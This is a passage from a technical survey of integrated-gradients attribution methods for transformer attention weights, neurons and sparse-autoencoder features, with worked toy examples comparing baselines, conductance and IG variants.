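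F = (2 + a₁ × 0 + a₂ × 2)²

At the actual attention this is again 2.4² = 5.76, but F(0) is now 4 instead of 1, because setting the attention to zero no longer removes the bias. The first connection's score falls from 2.72 to 0 and the second's from 2.04 to 1.76, so the second connection now scores higher.

The two versions give the same output when every attention row sums to one, but on AttAttr's path the rows sum to less than one whenever α is below 1. AttAttr's scores therefore depend on how the network would respond to attention matrices it can never receive. With a baseline whose rows sum to one, the scores would have the same total in both versions, but that total would still be divided differently among the attention entries.

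The scores' dependence on the attention weights is easy to defend. Someone who asks which connections a head used is asking about the implementation, so heads with different weights should get different scores. This doesn't justify dependence on where the value bias is placed, since the connections are the same in both versions. Anyone who compares AttAttr scores from two programs should check that both keep the value bias in the same place, and check which integration points each uses.

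A narrower form of invariance does hold. Two networks get identical attributions if they respond identically to every possible attention matrix, including those that softmax cannot produce. Linearity also holds for a fixed layer. The attributions for the difference between two logits equal the difference between their separate attributions, so one run is enough to examine why a classifier preferred one label to another. Linearity does not cover the ratio of two probabilities, because a ratio is not a weighted sum.

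### Adding scores across heads

Completeness holds for a given path, so the total attribution depends on which activations vary along that path. In the earlier example of two redundant heads, F = min(1, h₁ + h₂) with both head outputs h₁ and h₂ equal to 1, each head scores 0 when scaled alone and 0.5 when both are scaled together. Both results satisfy completeness for their own paths, but completeness does not guarantee that the single-head scores sum to the joint effect.

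The size of the error has a simple form. Write F(1, 0) for the output with only the first head active, and so on. The interaction between the heads is

I = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

The term I is the part of the joint effect that the heads' separate effects do not explain. If we scale one head at a time, each head's score includes all of I, so the sum of the scores counts I twice and differs from F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) by I.

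| Output | Interaction I | Scores, one head at a time | Scores, both together | Change from F(0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| h₁ × h₂ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | −1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, draw the same distinction for paths that run between a head's activations on two prompts instead of starting from zero. Moving one head at a time recovers the exact effect of replacing that head's activation, so they use it as the reference for accuracy. Moving all components together measures a different quantity because it includes interactions between them. By their count, the single-head version with 10 steps needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, while the joint version needs 10.

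Much of that computation is unnecessary for head totals. If only one head varies along the path, then by completeness its total equals the output with the head active minus the output with it replaced, which takes just two forward passes to compute. The integral is useful only for dividing the total between connections, or when several heads vary together.

### Adding scores across layers

AttAttr scores each layer on a separate path, so a layer's total is the effect of switching off all the attention in that layer and nothing else. Each total is meaningful by itself, but the totals are measured from different baselines.

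Suppose F = a₁ × a₂, where a₁ is a weight in one layer, a₂ is a weight in a later layer, and both equal 1. If Integrated Gradients is applied to each layer separately, each weight gets a score of 1, because setting either weight to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 2, but setting both weights to 0 changes the output by only 1. If both weights instead increase together from 0 to 1 along a single path, each gets a score of 0.5.

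Such relays are common in Hao and colleagues' account of BERT. One layer gathers information from a phrase at a single word, and a later layer carries the result towards [CLS]. If both steps are essential, each receives credit for the whole effect. If 12 layers formed a chain of essential steps, their totals would add up to 12 times the change in the output. But if two layers redundantly deliver the same information, so that either is enough, both totals can be zero.

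The attribution tree adds scores across layers anyway, both in its objective and, in the later version of the method, in choosing its top word. To choose that word, the method sums, over all layers, the scores of the connections through which each word receives information from other words. This favors a word that takes part in a long chain of connections over one that has the same effect in a single step. The tree may still be a reasonable picture of where information goes, but its total score doesn't equal any change in the model's output, and completeness doesn't justify the choice of top word.

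A joint path through all the layers would restore the guarantee, but it requires deciding how to treat the later attention matrices, which normally change when earlier layers change. One option is to store every matrix from the normal run and scale the stored copies. Another is to let each layer recompute its softmax and then scale the result, which also credits early layers with their influence on later attention patterns. Both options are complete but can divide the credit differently.

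For a classifier that reads only [CLS], such a path starts from the same output F(0) for every text, because no information from the words reaches [CLS] when all attention is off. This gives the common reference that Ouyang and colleagues wanted, without retraining the model. But a transformer with no attention in any layer operates very far from its training conditions, so the gradients along the first part of the path may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

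*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) computes additive layer scores along a path through the residual stream instead of the attention matrices. The path starts at a baseline vector (the average over the text's positions) and passes through the token's actual vector after each chosen layer, in order. At every point, the method applies only the model's final normalisation and output step to get the probability of a target token. Each layer's score is the change in this probability over the segment that ends at that layer. Since each segment begins where the last one ended, the intermediate values cancel, and the scores sum exactly to the final probability minus the baseline probability.

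In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the answer token "capital", the segment ending at layer 12 accounts for 0.96 of the probability. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", the final segment accounts for 0.59. These values depend on which layers one includes, because changes from skipped layers are counted toward the next included layer.

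To achieve this exactness, the calculation ignores everything later layers do with an earlier layer's output. If layer 5 outputs information that only layer 9 can turn into a prediction, the calculation credits layer 9. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores cannot both measure each layer's total effect through the full network and add up to the change in probability. In the product a₁ × a₂, for example, each layer's total effect is 1, so the total effects add up to 2, but the output changes by only 1.

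### Sensitivity to connections and to words

AttAttr satisfies sensitivity (a) for attention weights, by the same argument as for ordinary inputs. But this guarantee covers only cases where a single variable differs from the baseline, so it almost never applies to attention weights. Every row of every attention matrix sums to one, so each row differs from the all-zero baseline in at least one entry. Exactly one weight in a layer can differ from the baseline only if the layer has a single head and the text has a single token.

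When several weights differ from the baseline, important connections can score zero. If the residual in the two-token model is −0.7 instead of 1, the output is (−0.7 + 1.4)² = 0.49, the same as at zero attention, where it is (−0.7)² = 0.49. The slope goes from −1.4 to 1.4 along the path and averages zero, so both connections score 0. Yet removing either one alone lowers the output from 0.49 to 0.01. The scores are complete and break no rule. They correctly reflect that removing both connections leaves the output unchanged, but they are misleading about the effect of each connection.

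Sensitivity (b) is more useful in practice. It requires a score of zero for any connection that cannot affect the output, which is why every last-layer row except [CLS] has zero scores in a BERT classifier. Together with completeness, it also implies that if only one non-zero weight can affect the output, that weight must receive the whole change in the output.

None of this carries over to the words of the text. If a layer's value vectors are all zero, the attribution scores for its attention weights are zero, but the output may still depend heavily on the words through the residual stream. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between tokens, so a word's influence on the prediction must pass through attention in at least one layer, unless it is the token from which the model reads its prediction. The scores for any single layer can still miss that influence,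 and the zero totals of redundant layers show that the scores for all layers together can miss it too.

The exception matters most for language models, which predict the next word from the vector of the last token. A model may continue "San" with "Francisco" partly because of the vector for "San", which reaches the output through the residual stream without any attention. So the last word can be the most important one in the prompt without having any high-scoring attention connections. Measuring its contribution requires an integration path that changes the input embeddings.

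Another limitation is that an attention weight of zero always scores zero, because it equals its baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem for images, where a black baseline means that the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit for the model recognising it. In a transformer, the problem affects connections that matter because they are absent. Suppose the output is F = 1 − a, where a is a head's weight on a word that would count against the prediction. When a = 0, the output is at its highest because the head ignores that word, but AttAttr gives the connection a score of zero. Softmax weights are rarely exactly zero, but a weight of 0.001 multiplies the average gradient by 0.001, so the result is much the same in practice.

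Changing the baseline moves this blind spot to whichever values match the new baseline. *LIG* (2026) applies IG to token vectors within a single layer, using a baseline that replaces every token's vector with that of the token whose output it explains. That token does not change along the path, so its contribution to its own output is scored as zero even when it is clearly large. *LIG* replaces this zero with the token's score under a zero baseline, multiplied by the ratio of the other tokens' total under the new baseline to their total under the zero baseline. For example, if the token scores 2 under the zero baseline, and the other tokens total 4 under the zero baseline and 1 under the new one, the replacement score is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. By completeness, the other tokens' scores already account for the entire change, so adding 0.5 makes the sum too large.

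## Theory: attribution to other internal activations

Besides attention weights, IG can score other internal activations, such as the neurons of an MLP, the output of a head or a vector in the residual stream. In each case the path can vary either the input embeddings or, as in AttAttr, the internal value itself.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods: conductance, IG-inputs and IG-activations. They can give different scores even for a network with one internal unit, although their formulas look nearly the same. Below, y is the value of one internal unit, F is the output, x is the input (for a transformer, the embeddings of the text) and x′ is the baseline input.

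### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, started from ordinary IG and worked out how much of each input's attribution flows through a given unit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the units of a layer, and unit y contributes the term (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ). Putting only that term into the IG formula and adding over the inputs gives the unit's conductance:

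Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives take their values at the interpolated input x′ + α(x − x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler scores. Multiplying a unit's value by its gradient fails when the output has levelled off, as it does for inputs. Internal influence, another earlier measure, averages the gradient along the path but leaves out how much the unit changed, so it can get the sign wrong. For example, if a unit goes from 0 to −1 and the network passes it on unchanged, the output falls by 1. Conductance is then −1, matching the change in output, but internal influence is +1.

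The formula as written needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images because of the cost. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much cheaper form. Each input moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂y/∂xᵢ) over all inputs is the rate at which y itself changes, dy/dα. Therefore

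Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y)ₖ × (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

where yₖ is the unit's value at step k. A program runs the network on n interpolated inputs, records the unit's value and gradient each time, and multiplies each gradient by the unit's actual change since the previous step. The cost is about the same as for ordinary IG.

One method name and one formula can mislead implementers. Shrikumar and colleagues named their version Neuron Integrated Gradients, but Captum uses that name for a method that attributes a neuron's own value to the inputs. Arora and colleagues print an intermediate formula for conductance in which the unit moves in a straight line from y′ to y. Taken literally, that formula gives IG-inputs, but the stepwise sum below it is correct.

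The form that needs less computation shows that conductance is IG along the path the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a unit may reverse direction on this path. For example, suppose a layer has two units, u = x and y = 4x(1 − x), and the output is F = uy − ⅔u. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises to 1 and returns to 0. Only u differs between the two ends, and the output falls from 0 to −⅔. Yet the conductance of u is 0 and the conductance of y is −⅔. The scores satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity (a) for the layer's units. They are defensible because y did affect the output at intermediate inputs, but they would surprise anyone who compared only the baseline with the actual input.

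### IG-inputs

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) arrives at a similar formula for finding circuits in language models. The baseline is a second prompt that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" when the original is "The keys on the cabinet". Edge attribution patching, an existing shortcut, estimates how the output would change if a component's activation were replaced with its value from the other prompt. It multiplies the change in activation by a single gradient, taken on the original prompt, so it misses the effect if that gradient is near zero.

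Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average over blends of the two prompts' embeddings. For a single unit, the score is

IGinp_y(x) = (y(x) − y(x′)) × (1/n) Σₖ ∂F/∂y (x⁽ᵏ⁾)

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′). Their own version scores connections, using the change in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input. It also reverses the sign of the change and differentiates a loss, because it estimates the damage from corrupting the connection.

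The blended inputs also make it possible to use Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its normal one. At the original prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and edge attribution patching scores every connection as zero. At blended inputs the gradient is usually non-zero. The method also takes little compute, because each pass gives gradients for the whole network. In the paper's tests, five steps were enough to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small.

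### IG-activations

IG-activations leaves the prompt alone and interpolates the unit, as though it were an input to the rest of the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it to estimate the effect of replacing an activation:

IGact_y(x) = (y(x) − y′) × (1/n) Σₖ ∂F/∂y (x; y = y′ + (k/n)(y(x) − y′))

Everything computed before the unit keeps its normal value. The starting value y′ comes from a second prompt if there is one, and is zero otherwise. AttAttr applies this method to a layer's attention weights, starting from zero.

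Marks and colleagues write the sum without dividing by the number of steps, which they set to ten. The division is necessary because the score would otherwise grow with the number of steps. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which reuses the method, also describes the score as an average. Marks and colleagues include the starting value among their points but leave out the actual one, the reverse of Hao and colleagues' choice. Marks and colleagues also reverse the sign, because they measure the effect of removing the activation.

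A program can move many units in the same pass as long as none of them feeds another. Units in successive layers need separate passes, so the number of passes grows with the depth of the network. Hanna and colleagues describe a variant in a circuit-finding library by Miller and colleagues that ignores this restriction and moves every component at once. At each step the program mixes a component's current output with its output on the other prompt, but the current output has already changed because earlier components have moved. For example, in a simple chain with a starting value of zero, the first component is at half its normal value halfway along the path, and the second is at a quarter. The gradients are therefore computed along a different path from the one in the formula.

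### The three methods on small examples

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit y = x², and output F = y². As x goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. Because F depends on x only through y, one would expect y to receive an attribution of 1.

- Conductance multiplies the gradient 2y = 2x² by the rate of change 2x. The integral of 4x³ from 0 to 1 is 1.
- IG-activations moves y evenly from 0 to 1. The average of 2y is 1 and the total change is 1, so the score is 1.
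- IG-inputs moves x evenly and averages 2x², which gives ⅔. The total change is again 1, so the score is ⅔.

IG-inputs gives the wrong value because it averages gradients over equal steps of x, but y changes slowly at first and quickly later, so the low gradients near the start get too much weight. If y = √x instead, y changes fastest at the start, and IG-inputs gives 4/3, while the other two methods still give 1.

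The size of the error has a neat form. Conductance is the average along the path of gradient times rate of change, and IG-inputs is the average gradient times the average rate of change. The difference between an average of products and a product of averages is a covariance, so

Cond_y − IGinp_y = Cov(∂F/∂y, dy/dα)

with α spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first example this is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. The two methods agree if the unit changes at a constant rate, if its gradient is constant, or if the two vary without any linear relation. Arora and colleagues call the IG-inputs path integral "misspecified" but accept it as a reasonable approximation when the unit's rate of change is roughly constant.

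Hanna and colleagues tried a shortcut that does better on this example. It skips the blends and averages the gradients from the two original prompts. The gradients are 0 at y = 0 and 2 at y = 1, so their average is 1 and the score is exactly right. This works because the gradient increases linearly with y, and the score would generally not be exact for a more irregular network. Still, IG-inputs beat the shortcut on only one of Hanna and colleagues' six language tasks, which suggests that the intermediate points often add little.

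Conductance and IG-activations agreed above because only one unit had to account for the whole change. They can differ when units share it. Let y₁ = x, y₂ = x² and F = y₁y₂, with x again going from 0 to 1:

| Method | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| IG-activations, units together | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |

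Conductance gives more to y₂ because y₂ rises mostly late, when y₁ is already large. IG-activations increases both at constant rates, so it splits the product equally between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general rule that the total depends only on the path's endpoints, while the division between variables depends on the path itself. Someone studying how a change in the text reached the output has a reason to prefer conductance's division. The straight path of IG-activations is easier to justify for studying what the rest of the network does with the values it receives.

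### When the scores add up

Conductance is complete if the units form a full cut, meaning that all influence from the input to the output passes through them and no unit in the set feeds another. The output is then a function of those units alone, F(x) = G(H(x)), so the chain-rule proof of completeness for inputs also applies to the units, and their conductances add up to F(x) − F(x′). Dhamdhere and colleagues state this for any single hidden layer, which is correct if each layer feeds only the next. In a transformer, the residual stream vectors after a given block, for all tokens, form a full cut. The outputs of one attention block or the neurons of one MLP do not, because the residual stream carries information past them.

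Adding the residual stream to a block's score doesn't automatically fix this. Suppose the stream carries r = x into a block, the block adds r², and the output is F = r + r². As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 2. The block's output has a conductance of 1, but r has a conductance of 2 because its gradient includes the route through the block. These sum to 3. To get the correct total, one has to count only the part of r's conductance that bypasses the block, which is 1. Adding the scores of heads and MLPs from every layer causes the same double counting.

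For IG-activations scores to account for the whole change in output, the units must also form a full cut and be interpolated together. If their starting values come from the baseline input, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the same total as conductance. If the starting values are zeros, the total is F(x) − G(0), and G(0) may be an output that no text could produce. If the units are interpolated together but don't form a full cut, their scores add up only to the effect of replacing those units while everything that bypasses them keeps its normal values.

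IG-inputs attributions are not guaranteed to sum to F(x) − F(x′), even on a full cut. Their sum differs from it by the sum of the units' covariances, which may not cancel.

Attention matrices are not a full cut, because the text also affects the output through the residual stream and the value vectors. AttAttr is therefore complete only in the narrower sense, and conductance scores for attention weights don't add up to the change in output between the baseline text and the actual text.

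### Single neurons in an MLP

An MLP multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the MLP's neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, noted that this resembles attention, because each neuron weights one row of the second matrix much as an attention weight multiplies a value vector. A neuron's IG score with a baseline of zero is therefore the neuron's value times the dot product of its row with the average gradient at the MLP's output, the same form as a connection's score in AttAttr.

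Dai and colleagues wanted to find the neurons with which BERT recalls a fact. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and took the probability P of the correct answer as the output. For neuron i at the position of the blank, with actual value w̄ᵢ, the score is

Attr(wᵢ) = w̄ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

which they approximate with 20 steps. Zero is an easier baseline to defend here than for attention, because a neuron can be zero in normal operation and a row of softmax weights can't.

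A neuron may score high only because it helps with the grammar of one particular sentence, so Dai and colleagues score neurons on several differently worded prompts for each fact, about nine on average. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score, then select those kept for most of the prompts. This leaves an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact.

Their formula varies one neuron's activation and holds the others at their normal values. As with heads scaled one at a time, two forward passes would give each score exactly, but the scores would not generally sum to the change in output from varying all the neurons together. Two neurons that each suffice to recall the fact would both score zero and be excluded.

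Dai and colleagues report an average running time of 13.3 seconds per fact, which suggests that their program moves all of a layer's neurons together instead of moving each one separately. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so with 20 steps and nine prompts, moving each neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact. Moving each layer's neurons together would take 2,160, which is far more plausible in that time. If the program does this, the scores for a layer add up to the effect of zeroing all its neurons at the blank, and redundant neurons share the credit.

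In their main check, setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, against 1.5 per cent for neurons chosen by activation alone. If the neurons were moved singly when the scores were computed, this test nearly repeats the definition of the score. It's more informative if they were moved together, because a neuron's share of a joint effect need not match the effect of removing a few neurons.

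Social bias lies in how unequally a model treats two groups, so integrated gap gradients applies the same integral to a different output, the gap between the model's predictions for the two groups. A neuron that raises both probabilities by 0.2 scores zero, while one that raises the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.05 scores 0.1. For a signed gap, linearity makes this the same as scoring each prediction separately and subtracting, but this no longer works for the absolute gap when the gap changes sign along the path. As with knowledge neurons, the scores sum to the gap minus the gap that remains with those neurons at zero, but only if the neurons move together along the path.

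### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues therefore applied IG-activations to the features of sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many candidate directions, of which only a few are active at once. For an activation vector h, this gives

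h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its fixed direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the error, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small language model, the error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. They treat it as one more unit and score it alongside the features.

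Including the error keeps the scores complete. If all the features and the error move together from their starting values, h moves in a straight line, because it is a sum of them. With ḡ as the average gradient of the output with respect to h along that line, the scores are

- feature i: (change in fᵢ) × (ḡ · dᵢ)
- error: ḡ · (change in ε)

and they add up to ḡ · (change in h), the IG score of the vector itself. The autoencoder thus has no influence on the total when the path runs between two prompts. It only divides the total, just as attention weights divide the score of a head's output in AttAttr. Two autoencoders trained on the same vector can divide it differently, and completeness gives no reason to prefer one to the other. With zero as the starting value, h starts at b instead of at zero, so the total also depends on the autoencoder's constant.

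Features and errors form a full cut if they decompose the residual stream at every token. Those that decompose an attention or MLP output do not, because the residual stream also carries information around that output.

### From part of the input to a neuron

Conductance sums contributions that each belong to one input and one unit. Summing an input's contributions over all units in a full cut gives the input's ordinary IG attribution, and summing a unit's contributions over all inputs gives the unit's conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues extended this by summing over only part of the input, such as one region of an image, to find which neurons are responsible for that region's attribution.

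They also adapted Shrikumar and colleagues' shortcut. At each interpolated input, the program moves only the inputs in the chosen region slightly closer to their actual values and records how much the neuron changes. It multiplies this change by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, then sums the products over the path to get the region's score. One can check that the steps are small enough by computing the same score for the rest of the input and confirming that the two scores sum to the neuron's conductance.

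Lundstrom and colleagues took a photograph of two traffic lights and scored the filters of an image classifier for the region around the right-hand light. When they removed the top 1 per cent of filters, the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the IG attributions moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1 per cent as ranked by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions across the image. In a transformer, the region would be the embedding of a word or phrase, so the method could identify the neurons through which a word such as "not" affects a prediction.

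## Baselines: zero attention and its alternatives

AttAttr starts from attention rows that sum to 0. Softmax never produces such rows, so the rest of the network is never trained on this state. The baseline also retains information about the input, because the residual stream and all the other layers still work. With attention set to zero in one of BERT's twelve layers, the other eleven still move information between tokens, and the classifier may well reach the same answer.

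### How layer normalisation bends the path

The model's output along AttAttr's path is not proportional to α, because layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which depends on α.

Take a token whose residual vector r has length 1 and whose attention output o has length 3. Suppose the two are at right angles and both have mean zero. At point α their sum has length √(1 + 9α²), so after normalisation (leaving out a constant factor) the component along o is

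3α / √(1 + 9α²)

This function of α rises from 0 to 0.95, with half of the rise before α reaches 0.18. Its slope falls from 3 at the start to 0.09 at the end, so a single gradient at the actual attention would understate the effect about tenfold. That is a good reason to integrate, but most of the integrated score comes from the first part of the path, where the attention output is much weaker than in normal operation.

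The component along r, 1 / √(1 + 9α²), also changes, falling from 1 to 0.32 as α goes from 0 to 1. If the later layers use only that direction, AttAttr gives the layer's connections a total of −0.68, although nothing they supply points along r. The total is negative because the connections dilute the residual stream. The dilution is real, but the negative scores are easy to misread as evidence against the prediction.

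The size of this effect depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors. With an attention output of length 0.3 instead of 3, the slope falls only from 0.30 to 0.26, and the path is close to linear at this step. In models that normalise the input to each block, the same arithmetic applies one step later, when the next block normalises the sum.

### The neutrality objection

Ouyang and colleagues argue that the output at the baseline should represent the absence of any contribution, so that positive scores count for a prediction and negative scores against it. They argue that this output should also be the same for every text and every component, so that equal scores mean equal shifts in the output. In their view, zero attention fails both conditions in a standard transformer because other heads and the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past attention, stay active.

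The requirement that F(0) be constant is clearer than the requirement that it be neutral, because a binary classifier could count as neutral at 0.5 or at the share of positive cases in its data.

Their model has a single head and no skip connection, so F(0) is the same for every input. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that a person has just switched tasks.

The data came from 11 people who each wore eyeglasses with cameras and motion sensors for 38 to 89 minutes, and included 725 task switches marked by hand. Ouyang and colleagues converted the signals into ten types of event, such as a blink or the head starting to turn, and classified two-second windows. For each participant, they trained 15 models with different random seeds without using that participant's data, for a total of 165 models.

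At zero attention the output was 0.424, which Ouyang and colleagues consider a reasonable neutral reference because it is near the middle of the range. A neutral output could also be one that matches the share of windows containing a switch, which was 0.337 after oversampling. The output at zero attention is about as close to that share as it is to 0.5.

Zero attention is more natural in this model than in BERT because the model is trained on some attention matrices with rows of zeros. The program pads short windows to 30 events and sets the attention weights of padded events to zero. A window with no events would produce an all-zero matrix, but a text classifier has no equivalent input.

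A fixed F(0) makes the scores easy to read. In one window without a task switch, a long stretch in which the head stayed still had a total score of −0.423. Adding this to F(0), which is 0.424, gives almost exactly the model's output of 0.001.

To check whether the scores were reproducible, Ouyang and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when all models give each connection the same score and near 0 when their scores have nothing in common. It was 0.744 for a single model and 0.998 for the average of all 165. The second figure adds little. By the standard formula, averaging k models with a single-model ICC of ρ gives

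kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is 0.998 for k = 165 and ρ = 0.744. Even a poor single-model ICC of 0.3 would give 0.986. The figure of 0.744 is the informative one, and it suggests that a single trained model gives a fairly stable picture, with some variation from the seed and the training participants. Ouyang and colleagues calculated it only for their own design, so it can't tell us whether a neutral baseline made the scores more stable.

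They summed each column of the attribution matrix to get the total contribution of reading from each event, then averaged these totals by event type. A still head scored −0.348, a head speeding up 0.286 and a head slowing down 0.157. A steady gaze scored −0.112 and a blink 0.102. The other five types scored within 0.051 of zero. Finally, they trained new models on subsets of the event types chosen by these scores. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random window with a switch above a random window without one.

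| Event types kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| Still head only | 0.891 |
| The three head events | 0.906 |
| Still head, steady gaze and blink | 0.900 |
| The seven lowest-scoring types, all from the eyes | 0.776 |
| All ten | 0.909 |

The ranking clearly found informative events, but retraining is a weaker test of the attributions than it looks. It measures how much a model could learn about task switches from an event type, not how the original model used it. The people who marked the switches also relied on visible behaviour, such as someone looking up from paperwork to a laptop, so many ranking methods would probably have put head movements first. Ouyang and colleagues did not test another ranking.

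The design seems to lose little accuracy on this task. Its AUC was 0.909, compared with 0.918 for a transformer that reads the raw signals and 0.915 for an LSTM. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a sample of 11 participants gives little power to detect one. The models also differ in their inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the extra heads and the skip connection.

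The larger drawback is that the design requires a new model. Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, so removing it from a trained BERT or language model would destroy the behaviour one wanted to explain.

For an existing model, an easier remedy is to report F(0) next to the scores, which shows how much of the prediction was already present at the baseline. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used the model's output at the baseline to choose a baseline for ordinary IG on input embeddings. Their model, based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Because this score has a natural zero, they wanted a baseline for which the model's output was zero.

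They compared four baselines, which replace the embedding of every ordinary token with zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding, or the average of all embeddings. The zero baseline gave the output closest to zero at every text length except for a small range between 10 and 20 tokens. The output for the padding and average baselines changed with text length, which is the inconsistency that Ouyang and colleagues object to.

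Yet the choice of baseline made little difference to which words scored highest. When Aghababaei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those words, the output changed by nearly the same amount with zeros, padding and the average. The mask embedding did slightly but consistently worse. A baseline can thus rank words usefully even if it does not produce the ideal output. It is uncertain whether this holds for attention matrices, because changing the baseline there can reverse the sign of a score.

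### Other starting points

Most alternatives keep each row of the attention matrix summing to one, and the attributions mean something different with each alternative. In the table, S stands for the softmax inputs QKᵀ/√d, also called scores or logits.

| Starting point | Row sums along the path | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero attention | 0 to 1 | What did reading from tokens in this layer add to the output? | Softmax never produces it, and the prediction may survive it |
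| Uniform attention | 1 | What changed because the head preferred some tokens to others? | A head that normally contributes almost nothing starts by mixing in every token |
| Average attention over a dataset | 1 | What changed because the head behaved differently on this text than usual? | Texts must share a length and layout, and a head that never varies scores zero |
| Attention from a counterfactual prompt | 1 | Which differences between the two attention patterns changed the output? | The prompts must line up token by token, and the value vectors still come from the actual text |
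| softmax(tS), with t from 0 to 1 | 1 | Which logits moved the head away from uniform attention, and what did that do to the output? | The scores belong to logits, not to attention weights |

In a language model that cannot read ahead, a uniform baseline has to spread attention evenly over only the tokens visible at each position. The first row of the attention matrix then has a single weight of 1, the second row has two weights of ½, and so on.

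If a program implements the counterfactual row by swapping in only the attention matrix from a second prompt, the path starts from a hybrid that combines the second prompt's attention pattern with the original prompt's values. The output at that point is not the model's output on the second prompt.

### The toy model from uniform attention

The two-token toy model has attention weights 0.8 and 0.2, values 1 and 3, and a residual of 1, and its output is the square of their combined sum, 5.76. Uniform attention (0.5, 0.5) would give a head output of 2 and a final output of 9. On the way from there to the actual attention, the first weight rises by 0.3 and the second falls by 0.3. The slope falls steadily from 6 to 4.8, so its average is 5.4, and the attributions are

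- first connection: 0.3 × 1 × 5.4 = 1.62
- second connection: −0.3 × 3 × 5.4 = −4.86

With equal attention as the baseline, the two connections' attributions sum to −3.24, which is the output of 5.76 minus the baseline output of 9. With zero attention as the baseline, both attributions are positive and sum to 4.76. Both results are correct, because reading from the two tokens raised the output compared with reading from neither, and favouring the first token lowered it compared with reading from both equally.

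For comparison, suppose the head's average attention over a dataset is (0.7, 0.3), and that a counterfactual prompt gives (0.2, 0.8).

| Starting attention | Output at the start | First connection | Second connection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 2.04 | 4.76 |
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 9 | 1.62 | −4.86 | −3.24 |
| Average (0.7, 0.3) | 6.76 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| Counterfactual (0.2, 0.8) | 12.96 | 3.60 | −10.80 | −7.20 |

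The second connection's score changes from clearly positive to strongly negative, although the model and the text stay the same. So a claim that a connection "supports" a prediction is incomplete unless it includes the baseline.

The split between 1.62 and −4.86 is also less meaningful than it looks. The head can't raise one weight without lowering the other, so the only change was a shift of 0.3 from the second token to the first. The split depends on where the model adds its value bias. If the values are 0 and 2 and the model adds the remaining 1 outside the head, the same shift gives attributions of 0 and −3.24.

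Measuring each value relative to the average value under the baseline removes this ambiguity. That average is 2 in the original toy model, so the values become −1 and 1, and each connection scores −1.62. Both scores are negative because the head put more weight on a below-average token and less on an above-average one, and both changes lowered the output. The sum stays at −3.24 because the changes in a row's weights add up to zero.

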